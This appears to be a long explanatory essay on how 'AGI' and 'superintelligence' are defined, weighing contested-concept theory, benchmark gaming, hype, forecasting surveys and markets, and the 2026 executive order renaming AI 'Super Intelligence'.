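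Gallie also required all sides to derive their use of the concept from an original exemplar whose authority they acknowledge, a condition AGI may not meet. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, considers this condition the key to Gallie's theory, though other interpreters downplay it. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI satisfies it. The obvious exemplar is the human mind, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general, and Goertzel and Pennachin defined AGI without comparing it with people. Without a shared exemplar, people who argue about AGI may be using one word for several things, just as "bank" can mean a river bank or a savings bank. If so, they could stop arguing and use separate words.

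People can also adopt a rule despite deep disagreement. Astronomers disagreed about what a planet is, and in 2006 they voted for a definition that excluded Pluto. Some still object, but anyone can look up the official definition. The parties to a contract can likewise agree on a meaning of AGI without persuading anyone that it captures true intelligence.

Aguilera Briones does not propose another definition of AGI, but a procedure for judging the existing ones. An evaluator rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria:

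- whether competent people could test it and agree on the result
- whether it requires breadth
- whether it states how autonomous a system must be
- whether it specifies what the system must be compared with
- whether its meaning stays stable over time

The evaluator then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. There is no overall score.

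The procedure would help to settle some disputes. Aguilera Briones applies it to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The ten-domain definition uses the same adult for comparison but requires a system to match that person in every domain. Someone who makes the claim therefore takes the reference group from this definition but leaves out its demanding threshold. Once a critic points this out, the speaker has to explain why outperforming the adult at "many" tasks is enough.

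The procedure would not settle the argument between the owners of Veteran and Apprentice, though. Aguilera Briones rates OpenAI's charter "partial" on all five criteria, and Chollet's learning-based definition "high" on three and "partial" on two, which seems to favour Apprentice. But a definition can be easy to apply and still measure something an employer doesn't care about. The ten-domain definition gets the same five ratings as Chollet's, even though a system could meet one definition and fail the other, so the ratings give no reason to choose between them. Aguilera Briones accepts that the procedure doesn't decide which systems are AGI and is meant to expose who does.

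The ratings are one person's judgements, and no independent evaluators have tested whether they would agree with them. At least one rating looks generous, because the ten-domain definition gets "high" for testability despite the discretion it gives evaluators.

### Tests that stop working

Even a test that everyone accepts may not stay reliable. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and prestige. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to a test without making it more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that even the ARC-AGI tests escape the problem, since the publicity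 around them encourages researchers to chase scores in the same way.

Success can also change what people think a test measures. The "AI effect", which McCarthy complained about, is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. If people do this after every success, no system can ever qualify as intelligent. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss these abilities as merely mechanical to preserve humanity's distinction. Chess became less important in debates about intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Turing's imitation game had been the main benchmark since 1950, but the magazine observes that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, the result barely made the news.

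But raising the standard is sometimes right. Chess seemed a good test of general intelligence because people who play it brilliantly can usually do many other difficult things. Deep Blue could do nothing else, so its victory in 1997 was evidence that chess doesn't require general intelligence, which gave people a good reason to drop the test.

Suppose an examiner says that a machine is creative if it can write a good sonnet about the sea. A machine writes one, but most of the lines are copied from a Victorian poet. The examiner can correct the test by asking for a sonnet on a new subject, because he can explain what the first test missed and would fail a student for the same reason. The machine then writes good, original sonnets on twenty subjects. If the examiner now says that poetry was never creative and only novels count, he is protecting his conclusion, unless he can explain what was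 wrong with the sonnets as a test and says what would change his mind before the machine starts its novel.

As a similar safeguard, Aguilera Briones proposes that the people who maintain a test record each change and apply it only to future results. ARC Prize publicly justified replacing its first set of puzzles with a harder one and applied the change only to later results, although scores on the two sets are not comparable. It also kept to its earlier standard when it refused to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, since it had announced beforehand that a high score would not be enough.

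The AI effect also accounts only for rising standards, but standards have fallen too. In 2025 Altman replaced "outperform" with "at human level" in his description of AGI, and a wish to keep humans special can't explain that change. Sceptics have a reason to raise the standard, but a company that hopes to announce success has a reason to lower it.

Scientific American suggests that the concept of AGI emerged because people kept raising the standard for AI. This explanation fits those who revived the term in the 2000s better than it fits Gubrud, who was concerned with factories and armies.

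### Who gains from a vague term

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think vagueness serves the people who promote AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They say the term lets technology executives avoid accountability while collecting private investment and public money. They also say promises of AGI helped motivate limits on AI regulation, such as a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had just passed.

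*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, which nobody can check now. If a new kind of insulin doesn't work, the company that promised it has clearly failed, but a company that promises AGI could change the date, the application or the meaning of the word and keep its investors' attention.

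To show that companies keep the term AGI vague on purpose, one must show that they gain from the vagueness, that they know this, and that they keep the term vague for that reason. There is good evidence that they gain. In 2025, investors agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, though there was no agreed definition of the AGI it was promising. A vague goal can also attract engineers with different hopes, and a company with obligations that begin at AGI can argue that AGI has not arrived.

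Vague promises can benefit companies, but they could become common even if nobody planned them. Suppose ten founders promise exact results by a certain year and ten promise something vague. If most of the exact promises fail, investors will abandon the founders who made them, while the others can say they are still on course. After a few years, most of the surviving promises will be vague, even if every founder was sincere.

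Altman's footnote about the Microsoft contract in *Three Observations* is some evidence for the second premise. OpenAI and Microsoft also wrote a test for AGI based on $100 billion in profit, which Hanna and Bender call "a much more well-defined metric". OpenAI could evidently be more exact when a partner's money was at stake. This doesn't prove that it kept its public definition vague on purpose, because a contract, unlike a mission statement, has to settle who owes what.

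The best evidence for the third premise would be an internal message in which someone rejected a clear definition because it would create an obligation or disappoint investors. Belsunces Gonçalves compares AGI with tobacco, where companies manufactured uncertainty to delay regulation. Internal documents exist for the tobacco case, including a 1969 memo in which an executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The exhibits from Musk's lawsuit, however, reveal little about why OpenAI worded its definitions as it did.

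Belsunces Gonçalves relies mainly on AI leaders' public statements and documents. He says the ambiguity in Altman's changing claims about AGI's economic effects "is no accident", but Altman could have made the same statements if he was unsure or had changed his mind. Belsunces Gonçalves also claims that shifting predictions of when AGI will arrive often reflect funding cycles. But most of his examples come from different people, including Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who may simply disagree, and he doesn't compare the dates of their predictions with those of funding rounds.

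Another difficulty is that both promises and warnings count as hype. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, makes a similar argument in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* (Barfield, 2025). He thinks companies need their big investments to pay off and describes their warnings as a way to make the public depend on them. He may be right about some companies. But if praise and fear of AGI are both treated as part of the same strategy, it is hard to think of a statement that would count against the theory.

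Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University gave Barfield a more innocent explanation for the companies' confidence: people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for companies that use them. This explains sincere but extravagant predictions better than it explains vague definitions, which may simply be the result of carelessness. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a finding that most research papers don't define generality even when it is central to their argument. Academics also compete for money, but they don't have OpenAI's incentive to get out of a contract with Microsoft. The evidence therefore shows that companies benefit from vagueness and that Altman, at least, knew a definition could have disadvantages, but it doesn't yet show that anyone kept the term vague on purpose.

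### Dropping the term, defining it or naming abilities

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- A shared word hides disagreement about goals.
- Vague claims lead to experiments that cannot refute them.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money or luck decides which goals the field adopts, whatever their merit.
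- Developers use the promise of a "general" tool to put off deciding what it is for.
- Affected communities and experts from other disciplines have little say.

They recommend choosing specific goals, pursuing many of them at once, and letting more people take part in the choice.

They also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels. They admit they can't rule this out, but point out that people often like AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

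This is a good argument against giving a whole field one goal, since a researcher who wants to detect tumours earlier gains nothing from calling the work a step towards AGI. It is a weaker argument against using the term "AGI" at all. If researchers must have an overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "the support and benefit of human beings", which is at least as open to dispute. A machine that replaces miners protects their lungs but takes away their wages, so people will disagree about whether it benefits them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accept that contested terms can be useful, citing an argument that disagreement about "privacy" helps the concept adapt to new technology.

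A loose term can also direct attention to something worth studying. Toner mentions "life" as a fuzzy concept that is still useful. Biologists have no agreed definition of it and still argue about viruses, but biology has done very well. "AGI" could similarly direct researchers towards what current systems lack, such as lasting memory. But the definition of life rarely matters in biology, because a biologist can study how a virus copies itself without deciding whether it is alive. When a decision depends on the answer, as when a doctor has to determine whether a patient has died, people use specific criteria for the heart and brain. So "AGI" may be good enough as the name of a research field but too loose to be a good condition in a contract.

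Toner would drop the term "AGI" even in general conversation. She thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not human-level in most ways. She suggests that people who only want to say that AI could become far more capable can use "superintelligence", because today's systems are still far from anything that word might mean. This seems optimistic, because Makanju's 2024 denial already depended on how she defined superintelligence.

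The easiest remedy is to define the term whenever one uses it. This would resolve much of the ambiguity, but readers and journalists tend to repeat the term without the definition. Toner quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make "people's eyes glaze over" and that different people interpret them very differently. Toner proposes describing vivid events instead, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Everyone would recognise such an event, but by then it would be too late for a warning.

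Her proposal to name separate milestones is more useful for decisions, because the milestones can arrive at different times and have different consequences. Fully automated AI research could start an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as people could cause massive job losses. AI that could supply its own energy and chips would no longer need humans, and conscious AI might deserve moral consideration. A government worried about an intelligence explosion should watch for automated research even if no AI system can run a power station.

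Different purposes call for different thresholds. Aguilera Briones notes that a rule meant to prevent disasters should take effect early, even if that means some false alarms. But a contract clause that ends a partner's rights should not take effect by mistake. A single definition of AGI would therefore serve at least one of these purposes badly.

Separate milestones can be vague too. If people still approve the budget for each experiment, it is unclear whether AI research is "fully" automated, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. But separate milestones leave less to argue about. The owners of Veteran and Apprentice could agree that one system does 70 jobs well and that the other learns a new job from 200 examples. An employer could then choose between them without deciding which is AGI.

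## What the choice of definition does to forecasts

The date someone gives for AGI depends on how fast they expect AI to improve and how much improvement they decide is enough. Suppose that early in 2026, AI systems can do half of all desk tasks at expert level. A forecaster measures progress by the odds, meaning the share of tasks the systems can do divided by the share they can't, and she expects the odds to double every year. The odds start at 1 (50 ÷ 50) and rise to 2 after a year, when the systems can do two-thirds of the tasks, and to 4 after two years, when they can do 80%. The systems reach a share *s* of the tasks after log₂(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) years.

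| Share of tasks that counts as AGI | Odds | Years needed | Date of "AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | about 3.2 | 2029 |
| 99% | 99 | about 6.6 | 2032 |
| 99.9% | 999 | about 10 | 2036 |

The forecaster could truthfully give a journalist any of these dates without changing her belief about progress. Each extra nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the odds by roughly ten and takes about 3.3 more years. Definitions that say "nearly all" and "virtually all" sound alike but could easily be met several years apart.

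Forecasters can also predict similar dates for AGI while expecting different rates of progress. If a second forecaster expects the odds to double only every three years, but counts 90% of desk tasks as AGI, he will predict AGI in 2035. The first forecaster will predict 2036 if she requires 99.9%. However, she expects AI to do 94% of desk tasks by early 2030, while he expects 72%.

Real measurements suggest slower progress than the invented doubling every year. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success rose from 1.5 to about 2.3, which implies a doubling roughly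 every two years. On that trend, success would reach 90% in 2029, 99% in 2036 and 99.9% around 2043, so setting the threshold at 99.9% instead of 90% would move the date back by about 13 years.

Two data points are a weak basis for a date in the 2040s, and the workers judged only whether the results were minimally sufficient, a standard far below expert level. But Mertens and colleagues also found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps. If that continues, systems will reach the lower thresholds years before the higher ones.

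### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has had two questions about general AI open since 2020. One is "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" The other has the same wording without "weakly". In late October 2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first question and 8 November 2030 for the second.

The question about weakly general AI used to be about AGI. An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defines AGI as a single system that can do four things:

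- pass a Turing test good enough to win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in understanding sentences
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

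The harder question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio and has judges who try to unmask the machine. The system must also average 90% on a set of exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. Given suitable robotic hardware, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari.

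These criteria are much easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but they can give strange results. An AI that was better than every lawyer and programmer would fail the harder question if it couldn't fit the wheels on a model car. A system that solved very difficult research mathematics might fail the easier one because its training data included too many SAT papers. Systems with little general ability might also pass. In a very small market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, traders gave a 76% chance that the harder question is too weak to identify real AGI, according to Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*

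Both forecasts moved later and then earlier. In August 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. By June 2026 it had moved to June 2028, and by late October it was almost ten months earlier. In February 2025, the median for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2030. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, and it later moved to November 2030. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September may explain some of the latest change.

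In late October 2026, forecasters also put a quarter of their probability for the arrival of weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. This was possible because the official date is the day someone publicly describes the system, even if the judges decide only later that it qualifies. Many forecasters evidently thought the first weakly general AI might already exist.

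### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks about human-level AI using two definitions. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, is the point at which, for any occupation, machines "could be built" that do it better and more cheaply than people.

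The table gives the year by which respondents put the chance of each at 50%. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), and the newest come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
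| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Respondents put full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI, an order that is hard to defend. If machines could do every task in a surgeon's working day better and more cheaply than she can, they could do her job, unless a job includes something that isn't a task. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. However, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants were asked one question and others the other, so hardly any respondent need hold both beliefs.

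The definition of full automation of labour requires only that machines "could be built", and AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. This wording doesn't support the claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation RAND, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Such a requirement would explain a later date. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, although differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may contribute. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short that a machine could be tested on, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a judge.

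Even for a single milestone, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance of reaching a milestone would hit a given percentage, and others for the chance of reaching it by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years.

A reader who sees only one of these dates gets a very incomplete picture of what the researchers think. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations, and noted that people report the earlier dates for tasks far more widely than the later dates for occupations.

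The newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024, before any of the systems that people called AGI in 2026. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses. About 10% responded, and 1,580 of them remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

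### A demanding definition and a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts. The institute's definition of AGI specifies most of the details that others leave open. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

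The word "every" makes this definition hard to place on the invented curve. A system that could do exactly 90% of the tasks in each desk occupation would qualify, and on that curve it would arrive in 2029. A system that could do 99% of all desk tasks would arrive in 2032, but it would not qualify as AGI if the remaining 1% included most of what judges do.

The median expert's date of 2050 for AGI applies only if a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. A newspaper report of "AGI in 2050" would leave out this condition. With it included, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two dates reaches 62.5% in about 2057. Accounting for the condition therefore seems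 to make the median date about seven years later, though this is only approximate because it combines medians from a group.

AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts separate milestones instead of a single date for AGI. The first in Todd's list is an "automated coder", which could replace the entire software engineering staff of a company trying to build AGI. The next is a "superhuman AI researcher", which could automate all AI research and development. A later one, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

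An automated coder is a narrower target than AGI, and a company's own staff could tell how close it was. Outsiders would find this harder to judge, because a company might keep its engineers to choose projects or satisfy regulators even after an AI could do all their coding. For superintelligence, the last milestone, AI Futures requires an AI's lead over the best humans to be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 60 on a test and the best person scores 80, a superintelligence would have to score 120, which is impossible if the maximum is 100.

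Separate milestones also make an optimistic forecast easier to interpret. Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research and development before 2029. He thinks fully general AI could follow soon afterwards, but his 25% estimate doesn't cover that.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes four tests, including a video game | September 2027 |
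| Metaculus, first general AI | One system that passes four harder tests, including building a model car | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than most professionals in every desk occupation, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
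| Todd | AI that can automate AI research and development | 25% before 2029 |

### How much of the disagreement is about words

The median forecast is November 2030 among Metaculus's forecasters and 2050 among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, an apparent gap of about twenty years. The definitions seem to explain the gap, since passing Metaculus's four tests is much easier than outperforming good professionals in every desk job, as the Institute's definition requires. Forecasts for a standard that both groups would consider very high can be used to test that explanation.

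Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer is 28.1. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030. A superintelligence in any ordinary sense would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in practically every desk job, so it would meet the ability part of the institute's definition. January 2030 is still twenty years before the experts' 2050 and about 27 years before the date without the condition, so restating Metaculus's forecast this way removes practically none of the gap.

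The restatement is rough because medians don't strictly add, and only 357 people forecast the interval, compared with about 1,800 for weakly general AI. The institute also requires AGI to be on sale at a limited price, and the makers of a superintelligence could take some time to meet that condition. But even adding the upper quartile of the interval, 117 months, gives a date of only June 2037, so the two groups do expect very different rates of progress.

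The same calculation puts superintelligence ten months before the "first general AI". That order would make no sense under the usual meaning of "general AI", but Metaculus's definition includes building a model Ferrari, which forecasters may expect a superintelligence to need some time to learn. The wording therefore explains some oddities in Metaculus's dates, but not the gap between those dates and the experts'.

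The AI Impacts survey supports the same conclusion. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work and allows a system to cost five times as much as people. HLMI is harder to achieve in both respects, yet its median forecast date is eight years earlier.

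People can also disagree about whether a system is AGI while using the same definition. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra replied in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that it did not. Some of their disagreement may still be about words, since the charter's definition refers to "most" work and they would first have to agree on how to count it.

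Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a similar split in an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey gave everyone the same definition of AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% answered that it already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. The sample is small, and respondents may have interpreted "a wide range" differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain why some thought AGI already exists and others thought it impossible.

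Sarma and colleagues also conclude, in their review of forecasting methods, that differences in definition explain some of the disagreement but a substantial part remains when people use the same definition and information. Language models drafted most of their report under human direction, so its general statements deserve some caution. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides better evidence. On identically worded questions, differences between experts made up about half of all the variation in the forecasts.

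Changes over time are easier to interpret than differences between groups. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' surveys fell from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in the latest one, though the definition of HLMI stayed the same. The respondents changed, but most of the drop probably reflects new beliefs about progress.

### Scoring a forecast after the definition has changed

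People can score a forecast only if the event it predicts has a fixed definition. Suppose an executive defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most paid work, and gives an 80% chance that it will exist by the end of 2028. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for which lower is better, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

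If AI outperforms people at 30% of paid work at the end of 2028, the event the executive forecast has not happened, and her score is 0.64 (0.8²). But if by then she has started using "AGI" for systems that work at human level in many fields, the event has happened under her new definition, and her score is 0.04 (0.2²), which is excellent. Only the first score applies to the forecast she made. If she never stated her original definition, nobody can tell which score applies, and she learns nothing about her judgement.

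Small changes to a definition can also change which event a forecast is about. Manifold's copy of Metaculus's harder question requires a system to average 90% across exam subjects and score at least 75% in each, but Longterm Wiki's copy requires only the 90% average. A system that averaged 92% but got 70% in law would pass Longterm Wiki's version and fail Manifold's. If Metaculus changed the rule after people had made forecasts, the older forecasts may concern a slightly different event.

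In 1965, Good forecast that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His forecast is unusually easy to grade because he defined the machine clearly and nobody built one. The miss counts against him, though it doesn't refute the forecast, since he called the outcome only probable. Altman's prediction that AGI would arrive during Trump's term can't be graded in the same way, because he used several definitions of AGI the same year.

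Dario Amodei's predictions about powerful AI fall between these two. In his 2024 essay he wrote that such a system, smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Even if powerful AI never arrived, that statement wouldn't be proven wrong, because he gave 2026 only as a possibility. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast can turn out to be wrong, although it has no probability attached.

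As of late 2026, the second forecast should be graded "not yet met". OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof and its automated research intern suggest that some of the abilities Amodei listed are closer than sceptics expected. But different systems may have produced these results, people still direct the intern, and nobody has shown that one system outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields. If no such system has appeared by the end of March 2027, the forecast will have failed, even if AI has done brilliant work in mathematics by then. Anthropic could make the final grade depend less on who awards it by naming ten fields now, along with the judges who will decide whether a system leads in at least six of them.

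OpenAI's forecast of an AI research intern by September 2026 had a clear deadline. Its grade should be "claimed, but not independently confirmed", because the evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

### Markets on technology and markets on announcements

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms need rules for deciding how a question resolves, and those rules can matter more than the question's title. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, and the question resolved as "No". It would have resolved as "Yes" if OpenAI had made the claim about a mediocre model, and still as "No" if GPT-5 had been AGI but OpenAI had kept quiet, perhaps to avoid a dispute with Microsoft. Forecasters would therefore have done better to study OpenAI's contracts and publicity than its models.

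A similar question about GPT-6 Astra would have been hard to resolve, because the outcome would have depended on whether a personal opinion Brockman gave at a press briefing counts as a claim by the company.

Metaculus's two questions about general AI are mainly about technology, but either can also resolve through a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet the criteria. This is sensible if a company has run the tests and doesn't want to publish everything, but it also gives the company some power over the resolution date. Brockman's remark should not be enough, since he mentioned neither exam scores nor model cars, and both questions were still open seven weeks later. If people dispute whether a system meets the criteria for weakly general AI, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. For the harder question, such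 a committee can also resolve it without a statement from the developer.

The user-created Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* is linked to the Metaculus question, whose median was then October 2025, but also requires industry experts to agree. It doesn't name the experts or specify how many of them must agree. One trader declined to bet on the grounds that industry experts are biased. Another bet against weak AGI because of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that a single system must do everything. That bet may have been reasonable, but it meant that the market price partly reflected whether anyone would get an AI to play the game.

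## AGI and superintelligence in law and government

Companies cannot ignore a badly worded law the way forecasters can ignore a badly worded question. In September 2026, American politicians proposed two meanings for superintelligence that have almost nothing in common. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that could send people to prison for building it. Six days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the name "Super Intelligence" for all artificial intelligence, including simple tools such as spam filters.

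### Executive Order 14434

Trump announced the new name in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". He signed Executive Order 14434 a week later. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, tells agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It also says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

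The order has little legal effect. A law firm's analysis, Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and sets no penalty. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in federal law. The definition, in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (quoted from CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*). A spam filter almost certainly qualifies, because it applies a model learned from earlier mail to predict whether a message is junk. A federal agency should therefore describe its spam filter as Super Intelligence, though nobody would call it superintelligent in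 Bostrom's sense. The space and capital letters distinguish the two terms in print, but the terms sound the same in a speech.

The reasons given in the order don't match its definition. The opening section praises "today's frontier systems", claims they do much more than imitate human intelligence, and concludes that they represent a new era. That might justify a new name for the most advanced systems, but the definition applies the name to all the others too.

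The change also makes government documents harder to follow. According to 1news.az's Russian-language report *Белый дом*, the White House fact sheet on the order says that Trump repealed the Biden administration's harmful "SI" measures, although nobody called them that at the time. The same fact sheet refers to "America's AI Action Plan" because that was the plan's title. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also keeps its name. Someone who searches federal records for only "AI" or only "SI" will now miss some of the relevant documents.

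A more serious confusion is over what the government wants. At the UN, Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence", adding that he would not rein it in. Casar replied the next day that experts warn superintelligence could kill countless people, "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". Trump may have been promising to support the AI industry in general, or he may have been rejecting limits on systems far more capable than people, which many researchers consider the most dangerous technology of all. Common Dreams thought he was unaware of the technical meaning, and the order supports this because it uses the new name for ordinary AI. But a promise to encourage all AI would still include systems far more capable than people unless he made an exception.

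Hindustan Times explains the order as an attempt to improve AI's image. It cites a poll in which 71% of people preferred stricter controls on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A new name might change how people feel about the technology, but it would not address practical concerns such as electricity bills.

### Who has adopted the name

Federal agencies have started to comply. Arnold & Porter mention a notice in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology says it is updating its communications. Maalaimalar's *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?*, an article in Tamil, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials also use "SI".

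Business leaders can use whichever term they like. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Elon Musk corrected himself to say "SI" at a recent White House event, and that it was unclear how far other technology leaders would follow. Musk made the correction in front of the president, so it is weak evidence of what he says at work. On 8 October, Trump wrote on social media that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he did not threaten a penalty.

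On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia did sign a document with the new name in its title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement to monitor models, check those controls internally, hire outside auditors and give a board committee oversight. It applies these measures to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so the companies' commitments depend on what counts as a frontier model and would be the same if the title had said "AI".

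Foreign governments have even less reason to change their vocabulary. In late September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, but China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments can discuss the same systems under different names. Before agreeing to limit "superintelligence", however, they would have to establish whether the word meant all AI or only systems that surpass people.

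### The draft definition and the securities regulator

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress. The adviser must explain whether it should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI, and which other laws would need amending. Only Congress can write the new definition into law, but Arnold & Porter consider this the part of the order most likely to matter, because a new definition could change which products existing laws cover.

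The order says the definition should reflect the capabilities described in its opening section, such as amplifying "human ingenuity" and unlocking "new forms of creativity". These are poor legal tests because other tools, such as musical instruments, also do both. A drafter could keep the present statutory definition, which would at least be clear, or limit the term to the most capable systems, which would better match the capabilities the order praises.

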